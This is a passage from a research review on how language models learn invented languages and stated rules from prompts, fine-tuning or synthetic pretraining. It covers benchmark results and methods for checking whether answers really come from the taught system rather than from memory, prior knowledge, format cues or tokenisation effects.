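The results for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, show how misleading chrF++ can be. With a grammar of 46 rules, it translated 89% of sentences exactly when both languages used the English order of subject, verb, object. When the second language put the verb last, it got only 12% exactly right, although 80% of its translations had all the right words. Its chrF++ score was still 84, even though it had mostly failed to apply the word-order rules. Gemini's scores could likewise understate how well it used Visser's explanations, or greatly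 overstate how well it used the grammar as a whole.

The full GPT-5 model handled word order well, even Klingon's object-verb-subject order. Its main difficulty was the size of the grammar.

| Rules in the prompt | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact match | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% | 99.7 |
| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% | 94.0 |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% | 65.3 |
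| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% | 44.3 |

Most of the added rules appear to be vocabulary entries, and GPT-5's most common errors were wrong, untranslated or missing words. The decline therefore probably comes more from difficulty finding words in a very long list than from difficulty applying grammar. Petty, Goe and Linzen conclude that models can translate from stated rules alone, at least when the grammar is small and the sentences are short.

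Another of their results looks less sound. When either language had verb endings that agreed with the subject, GPT-5's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40%, even with the smallest grammars. They interpret this as a sign that agreement is hard. But in two of the three conditions with agreement, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had identical scores at each of the four smallest grammar sizes, which would be an odd coincidence if the models simply found the task hard. It may mean that many items had no single answer that a model could derive from the prompt.

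Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, compared rules with examples directly. They disguised French and Latin with a cipher that replaces some letters with single letters and others with pairs, and used a different key for each of 1,400 test items. Half of the French items were also written backwards, which turns endings into prefixes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated each item with three different prompts:

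- the word list
- the word list and the translated examples from a grammar excerpt
- the word list and the whole excerpt, with its explanations and examples

Every prompt included the dictionary entries needed for its item, so missing vocabulary could not explain the differences. The table shows the percentage of exact answers when the model reasoned step by step.

| Task | Word list | With examples | With whole excerpt |
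|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns, into the invented language | 0 | 15 | 66 |
| Plural masculine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Plural feminine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of 14 tasks, into the invented language | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Average of 14 tasks, into English | 2.4 | 22.8 | 32.4 |

The explanations raised accuracy on plural nouns from 15% to 66%, but the benefit nearly disappeared once the model had to combine several rules. The word list gave adjectives in the masculine, so a feminine plural needed one more step than a masculine one, and accuracy fell from 31% to 3%. On most of the harder tasks, the model scored zero with every prompt.

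Marmonier and colleagues may have found a larger benefit than Aycock and colleagues because they supplied a short, relevant excerpt instead of a whole book. Their excerpts also had few examples, so the model had less to imitate. The rules were still those of French and Latin, so the explanations may also have helped by leading the model to use what it already knew about those grammars.

The way a prompt presents the rules also matters. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models on translation from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the rules relevant to the sentence. Another went through the sentence phrase by phrase, gave each rule where it applied, and left blanks for the meanings. Most of the models scored higher with the second prompt, by as much as 11.9 points on chrF. But unlike the list, the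 second prompt also showed which words belonged together, so some of the gain probably came from doing part of the analysis for the model.

### RELIC and long chains of rules

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), tested how well models follow stated rules when they have no examples and no familiar kind of sentence to produce. The prompt contains a randomly generated grammar and a string of symbols, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string. One very small grammar has these rules:

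1. S → A B
2. A → C D
3. B → E F
4. C → t43, D → t51, E → t66, F → t72

Every string starts from S, which becomes A B. A then becomes C D, B becomes E F, and the last line turns C, D, E and F into symbols. The only possible result is "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer for "t51 t43 t66 t72" is no. In a larger grammar, the same letter can expand in several ways, so the solver has to search through the combinations.

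The benchmark has 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules for combining letters, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The invalid strings are random sequences of the grammar's symbols. Petty, Hu and colleagues gave no sample strings, because a model could use them to learn which symbols are common in valid strings and then answer without applying the rules.

Their tests date from April and May 2025. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%, while three small open models did no better than guessing. Every model scored near or below chance on the largest grammars. Accuracy also fell quickly as the strings grew longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

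Part of the reason is that the amount of work grows very fast. For a grammar with *G* rules and a string of length *n*, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to:

*G* × *n*³

A string twice as long therefore takes eight times as much work. Yet as the strings got longer, the amount of reasoning the models wrote peaked early, at about a tenth of what their limits allowed, and then declined.

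The GPT-4.1 models show their reasoning, so Petty, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify it. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules, but on longer ones they mostly guessed. GPT-5 agreed with human judgments on 83% of 62 sampled answers. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but its length followed the same pattern, which suggests they also switched to guessing.

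Some guesses relied on the length of the string or on how many rules could produce one of its symbols. GPT-4.1-mini accepted nearly every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings regardless of length. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 rejected one string because it didn't contain "t27", a symbol that was not in the grammar, and the answer counted as correct because the string happened to be invalid.

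Newer models can probably handle larger grammars, and a model that can run code could solve any of these problems with a short, standard program. Petty, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may know the method from training, in which case *RELIC* tests whether they can apply a familiar method to unfamiliar rules. Its results still show that a model can describe the right procedure and then not carry it out. An experimenter who sees only yes-or-no answers could easily mistake this for a failure to understand the rules, or a lucky guess for success.

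### Separating the rule from the examples

Tests of intent often change an instruction and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it. If the prompt also contains examples, the result may depend more on them than on the instruction.

Suppose one version of the prompt says plurals take *ka-* and another says they take *mo-*. If the experimenter rewrites the examples to match each rule, a model that ignores the rule will get both versions right by imitating the examples. If the examples keep *ka-* in both versions, the same model will seem unable to follow the new rule, when it may only have given the examples more weight than the rule. Models often ignore part of the prompt, as Dou and colleagues found with CL-bench.

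The most direct remedy is to include questions that can be answered from the rule but not from the examples. In the language with *ka-* and *kar-*, translating "birds" is such a question if all the example nouns begin with consonants. A model that applies the rule will write *karilu*, and one that imitates the examples will write *kailu*. Marmonier and colleagues designed their test words this way. The grammar excerpt included an example of the form for some words and only the rule for others. Most of the words did not appear in it at all.

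The experimenter should also test the rule and the examples both together and apart, which takes four prompts. These made-up scores show why all four are useful:

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 90% | 45% |
| Without the rule | 86% | 3% |

The rule adds 42 points when the examples are absent, so the model can use it, but it adds only 4 when they are present. An experimenter who ran only the full prompt might take the 90% as evidence that the model was following instructions, although the examples alone produce 86%. The 4 points also understate the rule's possible effect, because the examples leave little room for improvement. Questions that can be answered only with the rule avoid this problem.

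The experimenter can also make the rule and the examples contradict each other, for example by stating *mo-* in the rule and using *ka-* in the examples. The answer then shows which the model followed, but neither answer is clearly wrong, because a sensible reader might conclude that the rule contains a misprint. If the experimenter wants to score answers as right or wrong, the prompt should state which has priority.

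The comparison is fair only if the prompts are otherwise alike. Each should contain the same word list, since vocabulary explained most of the variation in the Kalamang scores. An experimenter who removes the rule or the examples should replace them with irrelevant text of the same length, because a shorter prompt may be easier to use. Exact match is again the better score, since the *r* missing from *kailu* would barely change the chrF++ score.

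A model that scores low with the rule alone may be disregarding rules, but it may also be unable to find the rule in a long prompt or combine it with others, as with RuleWorld. Asking the model to state the relevant rule before applying it would help distinguish these causes.

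## Teaching the system by fine-tuning

An experimenter can also teach a model an invented system by fine-tuning, so that the prompt needs no teaching material. This takes longer than writing a prompt and requires access to the weights or to a developer's tuning service. Fine-tuning is the better choice when the system is too large for a prompt. A full language may need tens of thousands of example sentences, and even GPT-5 made more mistakes as the number of rules in its prompt grew. Fine-tuning is necessary when the model must learn the system before the main experiment begins, for example before a weak supervisor starts training it. It can cost little, as it did for the small Kalamang translator.

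### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods using strings of symbols from invented grammars. They taught 18 open models the grammars, either by fine-tuning on sample strings or by putting sample strings in the prompt without instructions. They then checked whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than copies with one symbol added, removed or replaced. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

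Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 after training on about 500 strings. Prompting with up to 32 strings was less reliable, with average scores ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, although prompting came close in three models of about 7 billion parameters.

Ghosh and colleagues also wrote the same grammar with digits, Latin letters and tokens that hardly ever occur in pretraining text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the choice of symbols affected prompting much more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with the rare tokens. A model may therefore do badly on an invented language in its prompt partly because the symbols are unfamiliar, and fine-tuning reduces this problem.

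Fine-tuning taught the models the original grammar more accurately, but it lost this advantage when Ghosh and colleagues tested them on altered versions of it. Both methods then scored about the same, and did well only on the version closest to the original.

### What models already know of existing conlangs

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of fine-tuning on conlangs, also measured what models knew beforehand. It collected English translations for 21 existing conlangs, five a priori and 16 a posteriori. The collection has more than 21 million sentence pairs, all but about 430,000 of them in Esperanto. The study tested ten open-weight models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on translation in both directions.

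The scores use chrF++, which gives some credit for copying the source sentence, especially when the two languages share words. Jeong and colleagues therefore also calculated how far each score exceeded the score for copying the source unchanged.

| Models and direction | A priori | A posteriori |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, into English | 14.5 | 35.2 |
| Open-weight, into the conlang | 9.2 | 21.3 |
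| Open-weight, into English, above copying | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Open-weight, into the conlang, above copying | −1.8 | 5.9 |
| Proprietary, into English, above copying | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| Proprietary, into the conlang, above copying | 15.6 | 22.6 |

When translating into a priori conlangs, the open-weight models scored lower than they would have by leaving the sentence in English. They did better on a posteriori languages, probably because they recognised borrowed words, such as *human* and *dignitate* in Interlingua. Volapük also borrowed its words, but its inventor altered them so heavily that models scored much lower on it.

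When translating into English, the two proprietary models did almost as well on a priori languages as on a posteriori ones, so they must have learned many of the words in training. Both correctly translated "A woman is reading" into Klingon as *laDtaH be'*, while all ten open-weight models failed. Klingon may therefore be nearly new to a small open model but familiar to a leading one.

Jeong and colleagues directly estimated how much exposure OLMo 2, a model whose pretraining text is public, had to each conlang. They took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from each language and counted their occurrences in that text. Greater exposure correlated with higher scores for a posteriori languages (0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions), but not for a priori ones. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't help with a priori languages, because there were only five of them, and the proprietary models'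 results suggest that enough exposure does help.

Word lists in the prompt helped more with a priori languages than with a posteriori ones. For each word in a sentence, Jeong and colleagues supplied the dictionary entry with the closest spelling. The average gain for Qwen3.5-9B was 9.8 points on a priori languages and 5.1 on a posteriori ones, and for OLMo 2 13B it was 8.2 and 6.2. One would expect this difference if the models already knew many of the words that a posteriori languages borrow.

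### How learning curves depend on vocabulary

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on eight of the languages. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They measured progress each time the number of training tokens doubled. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English into six of the languages. Klingon and Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages, are a priori.

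| Training tokens | Quenya | Klingon | Lojban | Toki Pona | Lingua Franca Nova | Interlingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| 16,384 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 26.8 | 45.9 | 60.3 |
| 131,072 | 41.5 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 49.6 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| 1,048,576 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 70.8 |

Scores for the two a priori languages stayed low for about 16,000 tokens and then rose steeply. The graphs exaggerate this a little because they show tokens on a logarithmic scale, but the average score for Quenya and Klingon did rise more slowly at first, by 1.8 points over the first 16,384 tokens and 4.5 over the next 16,384. Kotava, an a priori language designed for international communication, followed a similar curve, so the pattern isn't limited to languages from fiction.

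Borrowed vocabulary evidently helps a model at the start, but only if the words are still recognisable. Lojban's words also derive from natural languages, but few look familiar, and its curve resembles Klingon's. Toki Pona started almost as low but improved much sooner, probably because it has so few words. Both cases suggest that models start slowly mainly because they have to learn the words, although Jeong and colleagues didn't test this directly.

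An experimenter who stops fine-tuning after 10,000 tokens might wrongly conclude that a model can't learn an a priori language. With an a posteriori language, it is easier to overestimate what the model learned, because it may have scored nearly as high before fine-tuning. The score before fine-tuning and the gain afterward are both worth reporting.

The final scores are harder to compare. Each language has its own test sentences, drawn from the same sources as its training sentences. For several languages, those sources include translated text from the game *Minecraft*, so part of the rise in scores may come from learning stock phrases.

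### Reciting a fact and using it

A model can memorise facts in fine-tuning and still be unable to reason with them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models knew at most 6% of them beforehand. One fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos.

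The models recalled 97% to 99.8% of the individual facts but answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions correctly. When asked what two items had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs, they were right 77% to 98% of the time. But these questions may need little reasoning, because the model has already memorised the answer as a fact about each drug.

Dai and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. While a model answered a two-step question, they copied its internal representation of the starting item from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, which is an upper limit because they needed the correct answers to find those layers. They conclude that the fact is often present in the model but not in the layers that carry out multi-step reasoning.

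Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar weakness with invented facts. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities that always put the name first. When given the description and asked for the name, the model scored close to zero, but it scored almost perfectly when the same sentences were in the prompt.

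The same researchers built a larger set of facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". A model that has learned that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning, but by less. Fine-tuning alone now gave some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the training text supported them.

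Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with rules, which is closer to a fictional rulebook. They made up a procedure for transforming expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, and trained the model on some combinations of its rules but not others. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on the new combinations, especially when there were few examples.

These results are consistent with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning was better at teaching models to recognise more strings of the kind they had trained on. The tests here instead required models to use what they had learned in a new way.

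Better training material can narrow the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training text in its prompt, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than prompting. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports substantial gains in two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B, after training on stories about the new facts and on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

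But if the added material includes the inference being tested, the model may only be reciting again. An experimenter should therefore keep some combinations of rules out of all the training data. For instance, a model that has memorised the Orsel ferry fares should be able to work out the fare for a 70-year-old with a goat without having seen that case. If it can't, its mistakes in a later test of intent may only mean that it couldn't use the rules.

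### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the invented system. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models learned new facts slowly and sometimes began to give false answers as a result. Lampinen and colleagues mixed question-and-answer examples into their nonsense articles so that the model wouldn't get worse at answering questions.

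There is less evidence about invented languages and rules. Jeong and colleagues scored only translation, so their results don't show whether learning Klingon made the model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. Removing the added LoRA weights restores the original model, but the weights can affect any answer while they are in place. A model that has learned fictional contract law might also apply it to real contracts.

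The experimenter can check for damage by asking the model the same ordinary questions before and after training, and can also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text. If both copies get worse, the cause is probably the fine-tuning itself rather than the invented system.

### Grammars unlike any human language

Some invented grammars may be harder to learn even for a model with no pretraining. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn "impossible" languages, with rules no human language could have, as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and altered versions of it. Some versions had their words shuffled or reversed. Others moved the verb's ending, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf"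 became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks a singular verb and always comes four words after the verb.

They measured learning by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently and did worst when each sentence was shuffled into a different random order. The difference was small for the displaced verb endings, but in a closer test, the models predicted the ending more confidently when it came right after the verb.

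Kallini and colleagues suggest that models favour languages in which words that help predict one another are close together. These models had no earlier training, so the preference must come from their design and the way they learn, and removing the pretraining prior would not remove it.

Later work disputes how general the preference is. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages. GPT-2 did better on the natural version in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give, and in many cases the two learning curves were nearly identical. They split text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which may partly explain the disagreement. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two.

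*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) raises another objection, that some of the altered languages are more complex or random. A random word order is harder for any learner to predict, so high perplexity on such a language is weak evidence that a model prefers human grammar.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the work to larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuning them on the altered languages. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on the matching ordinary English.

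| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reordering for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to model size and a greater reliance on meaning. But the smallest Qwen model had much smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size, so size can't be the whole explanation. The newer models were also pretrained on far more English, which may have helped them handle altered English. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

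The main thing to control when designing a test language is the distance between related words. If one version of a rule puts a marker beside the verb and another puts it four words later, a lower score on the second may reflect a preference for short distances rather than any knowledge of English. Both versions should put the marker at the same distance from the verb.

### Pretraining on synthetic languages alone

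A more radical way to keep knowledge of real languages out of a model is to train it from scratch on artificial data. In an early example, *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (Ri and Tsuruoka, 2022) trained small networks on sentences of meaningless tokens that came in matching pairs, like brackets. The networks were then frozen, and only new representations of English words were trained. Networks that had seen nested pairs predicted English better than those that had seen crossing pairs, and networks pretrained on English, Spanish or Japanese did better still.

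Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich went further in *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026), training a model without any natural language. The model has 300 million parameters, reads raw bytes, and trained on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data. Each training sequence came from a new random "language".

Each language is a small network of 8 to 32 nodes with randomly chosen connections. At each step, most nodes update their values based on the nodes connected to them, with some random noise. A few nodes update less often. The program then reads eight of the nodes as ones or zeros, which together make one byte. The resulting byte sequences have no meaning, but they resemble real text in some statistics, such as how often the most common symbols occur.

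Since no language ever repeats, the model can only predict the next byte by working out the language from the bytes so far. The ideal prediction averages over all the languages that could have produced the sequence:

P(next byte | bytes so far) = Σ P(next byte | bytes so far, language) × P(language | bytes so far)

The second term starts from the probabilities the designers chose for each language and changes as evidence accumulates. The model therefore still has a prior, but the designers know exactly where it came from.

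Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the model Wikipedia text in six languages, without changing its weights. After a million bytes of context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits to encode each byte, depending on the language, compared with eight bits when guessing every byte value with equal probability. It also compressed computer code, speech and four other kinds of data better than two standard compression programs.

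This is good evidence that a model can pick up a lot of structure from context alone. But the researchers chose their training settings partly by how well the model did on natural language, so real text indirectly influenced it. They also acknowledge that even after a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the model's predictions are worse than those of modern language models.

Artificial pretraining also lets experimenters control the order of the training material, which would be hard to do with a commercial chatbot. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a synthetic language of short personal profiles, with ranked rules about which names, jobs and places can go together. The researchers varied how they presented the material during pretraining, then fine-tuned the model only on sentences that obeyed the rules.

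A model trained without human text is very unlike the models people use. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model can't summarise a lease, for example, because it learned to predict sequences, not to carry out requests. It also can't show how an assistant responds when an instruction conflicts with habits learned from human text, because it has no such habits. Studying that requires an ordinary pretrained model, even though fine-tuning it on an invented system leaves its earlier knowledge in place.

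## Checking that answers come from the taught system

A model can give the right answer in an invented system without using the rules the experimenter taught it. It may remember the item, know something about the language or topic, or guess from the format of the question. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because the model may not have learned the rules, the tokenizer may have split the new words awkwardly, the task may have needed more steps than the ordinary version, or the material may have looked strange. An experimenter can often tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the test at a time.

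### Memory of the item

The quickest check is the no-context control, which tests a model without the teaching material. Models got few answers right without it on *LingOly-TOO* and CL-bench, but newer ones do much better on olympiad puzzles. In *Load-Bearing Context* (August 2026), Neh Majmudar and Elena Filatova of the City University of New York removed every example from 53 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 0.27 by exact match without the examples, compared with 0.73 with them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.17 without them and 0.43 with them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.15 and 0.31.

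A model that scores above chance without the teaching material may have memorised the answers, or it may already know the language. Testing it on new items helps tell these explanations apart. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) used scrambled-alphabet letter puzzles that another team had put online in August 2023. Their version of GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, so it could have seen the puzzles. They therefore wrote new puzzles with a different scrambled alphabet, and also gave the old ones to a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023. Scores barely changed in either case, so memory of the published puzzles is unlikely to explain them.

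### Knowledge of the language or topic

A wrong answer can reveal prior knowledge that a right answer would have hidden. A 2015 olympiad puzzle shows place names in the Georgian alphabet next to their English versions, and the solver has to work out the letters and transcribe more names. One of these, საქართველო, spells "Sakartvelo", the Georgian name for Georgia. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, report that GPT-4o answered "Sakartvelo" but o1 answered "Georgia", which is a correct translation but can't be worked out from the letters.

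Majmudar and Filatova suspect that o1 read the word correctly and then translated it. To test this, they wrote a similar puzzle with Greek place names in capital letters and asked for ΕΛΛΑΔΑ. This time o1 gave the expected word, but spelled it "Elláda", with an accent that appeared nowhere in the puzzle, and added that it was the modern Greek word for Greece.

These are only two words, and o1 got the rest of the Georgian puzzle right, so it could evidently read the letters. It may also have thought "Georgia" was the expected answer. But the puzzle illustrates why some items should have a right answer that differs from the one background knowledge suggests.

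Another check is to remove the rules and keep everything else. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. They gave models facts about a fictional family, mainly who was whose parent, and rules that defined other relations, such as "aunt". The models had to judge whether statements about the family were true. The table gives percentage accuracy on one family tree, where guessing would score about 50%.

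| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names for relations, with the rules | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary names, without the rules | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Meaningless labels such as "r1", with the rules | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary names attached to the wrong relations, with the rules | 48.9 | 73.4 |

The test used fictional people but real family relations, such as "aunt", which GPT-4 had already learned in pretraining. Removing the rules from the prompt made no difference to its results, so its 90% score is not evidence that it can apply rules from a prompt.

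### Deleting the example that a question depends on

Removing all the teaching material is a blunt check, because it leaves the model with a very different task. *Load-Bearing Context* instead deletes one example at a time and leaves the rest of the puzzle alone. To choose which example to delete, it uses the Question Damage Score:

*D*<sub>Q</sub>(*j*) = the number of questions that need at least one word found only in example *j*

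A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or in its official answer. Suppose a solver gets four example sentences in an invented language and has to translate "the bird runs" and "the fish runs".

| Example | Word found only here | Questions that need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mok tiru*, the dog sleeps | None | None | 0 |
| *ilu tiru*, the bird sleeps | *ilu* | "The bird runs" | 1 |
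| *mok vasa*, the dog runs | *vasa* | Both | 2 |
| *fen tiru*, the fish sleeps | *fen* | "The fish runs" | 1 |

Deleting "the dog sleeps" does no harm, because both its words appear elsewhere. Deleting "the dog runs" removes the only source of *vasa*, so a solver could not work out the answer to either question. A puzzle is "fragile" if at least one of its examples scores above zero, and "robust" if none does. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 were fragile and 7 were robust.

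Each puzzle then had three versions: the original, one with a randomly chosen example deleted, and one without its highest-scoring example. The models were prompted to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't solve. Deleting the highest-scoring example lowered Gemini's average from 0.73 to 0.66, GPT-5.4's from 0.43 to 0.41 and Claude's from 0.31 to 0.29. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. Small drops are expected because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the deleted example. If a deletion affects two of ten questions, the score can fall by at most 0.2.

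Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Some of these were puzzles on which the model had also abstained in the original version. Excluding them, GPT-5.4 abstained on none, Gemini on 2 and Claude on 21. Claude abstained about as often after a random deletion (10) as after a targeted one (11), so its abstentions had little to do with what was deleted. These counts are per puzzle rather than per question, so they may miss cases where a model declined only the question affected by the deletion.

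The models were also shown each original puzzle with its answers, then the altered version, and asked to judge whether the answers still held. After the targeted deletion, Gemini judged 33 of the 46 fragile puzzles unsolvable, Claude judged 28, and GPT-5.4 judged 23. Yet on 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored no lower on a version it had judged unsolvable than on the original (the same on 14 and higher on 7). On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

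The 21 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because each score covers a whole puzzle. Gemini could have missed the damaged question both times and still tied, and one of the ties is between two scores of zero. The gains may be chance, since each model attempted each version only once. On the Ulwa puzzle, Gemini fell from 1.00 to 0.60 after a deletion that it had labelled harmless. *Load-Bearing Context* treats such drops as brittleness, but they also suggest that scores vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

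The most convincing cases are five puzzles, on Estonian, Ilokano, Old English, Swedish and Welsh. In each, Gemini got every question right in a version it had labeled unsolvable, including the damaged questions. Most of these languages have plenty of text online, so Gemini had probably learned the missing words in pretraining. Its labels could also have been wrong.

Another limitation is that the score counts whole words, separated by spaces. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, *mahāmatto* ("minister", as the subject of a sentence) appears in only one example. If that example were deleted, a careful solver could still rebuild the word from *mahāmattam* (the same noun as an object) and the *-o* ending of other subjects, but the score would count it as lost. According to an appendix to the study, whole-word counts can only underestimate the damage from a deletion, but in this case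 they overestimate it. The study relies on the model judges to catch such cases, and they may also make mistakes. The study also never deletes two examples at once, so it misses information that two examples share.

This check should work better with an invented language than with a real one, because a model can't learn from ordinary training text that *vasa* means "runs". If it still writes *ilu vasa* after the deletion, either the word appears elsewhere in the prompt or the test has leaked into the training data. Experimenters should score the damaged questions separately and run each version several times.

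### Guessing from the format

A model that can't solve a puzzle may still produce an answer in the right format. In match-up puzzles, the solver pairs sentences with a shuffled list of translations. When o1 failed at these, it often listed its answers in alphabetical or numerical order. Majmudar and Filatova noticed this in five puzzles and gave the answers no marks, even where some pairs happened to be right. An automatic marker would have given partial credit, since a random pairing gets one match right on average, however long the list is.

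A test's format can also help a model in less obvious ways. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's digit matrices are three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell blank, modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved the blank to a random cell. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, whereas people scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the new ones. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, so it hadn't simply overlooked the change. Replacing the digits with other symbols hardly affected its score.

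The numbers in the grids were new, but the blank was in the last cell, where it usually is in such tests. This familiar position may have helped GPT-4, though it also suits a language model because the answer then comes next in the text.

The order of the options also matters. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 and people which of two stories was more like a third. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first, but in only 13 of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. Shuffling the options and moving the blanks will reveal most guessing of this kind. Where part of the text stays readable, an irreversible cipher like that of Fang and colleagues shows how much a model can guess from what is left.

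### Awkward tokens

A model's low score on an invented system may be partly due to the tokeniser. Tang and colleagues tried several kinds of label for the relations in their family trees. With step-by-step reasoning but no worked examples, ChatGPT scored 57.0% with labels like "r1" and 54.4% with random strings like "yufevh". They attributed the difference to tokenisation, because tokenisers tend to split random strings into single letters.

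But ChatGPT did no better with single-token nonsense words, scoring 53.2%. It seems to have treated these as typing errors. It read "atis" as "artist" and "inely" as "inner circle", then reasoned about muses and literary rivalries. It treated the longer strings similarly, reading "ntoea" as "not outgoing". ChatGPT may therefore have scored poorly because it kept assigning meanings to the labels, however they were split into tokens. All of these scores are close to chance and come from one family tree and a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

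Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) control for tokens better in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, with formal rules for what each symbol does. In one altered version, familiar symbols swap meanings, so "+" subtracts. In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols and keywords.

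The version with exchanged meanings has the same number of tokens as the original, so neither tokenisation nor length can explain a lower score on it. Because the ancient script takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as many tokens, Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with new symbols of one token each. Its accuracy stayed low, so tokenisation was probably not the main problem. Across the models, accuracy in predicting a program's final result reached 90% under the ordinary rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with altered rules and more complex programs.

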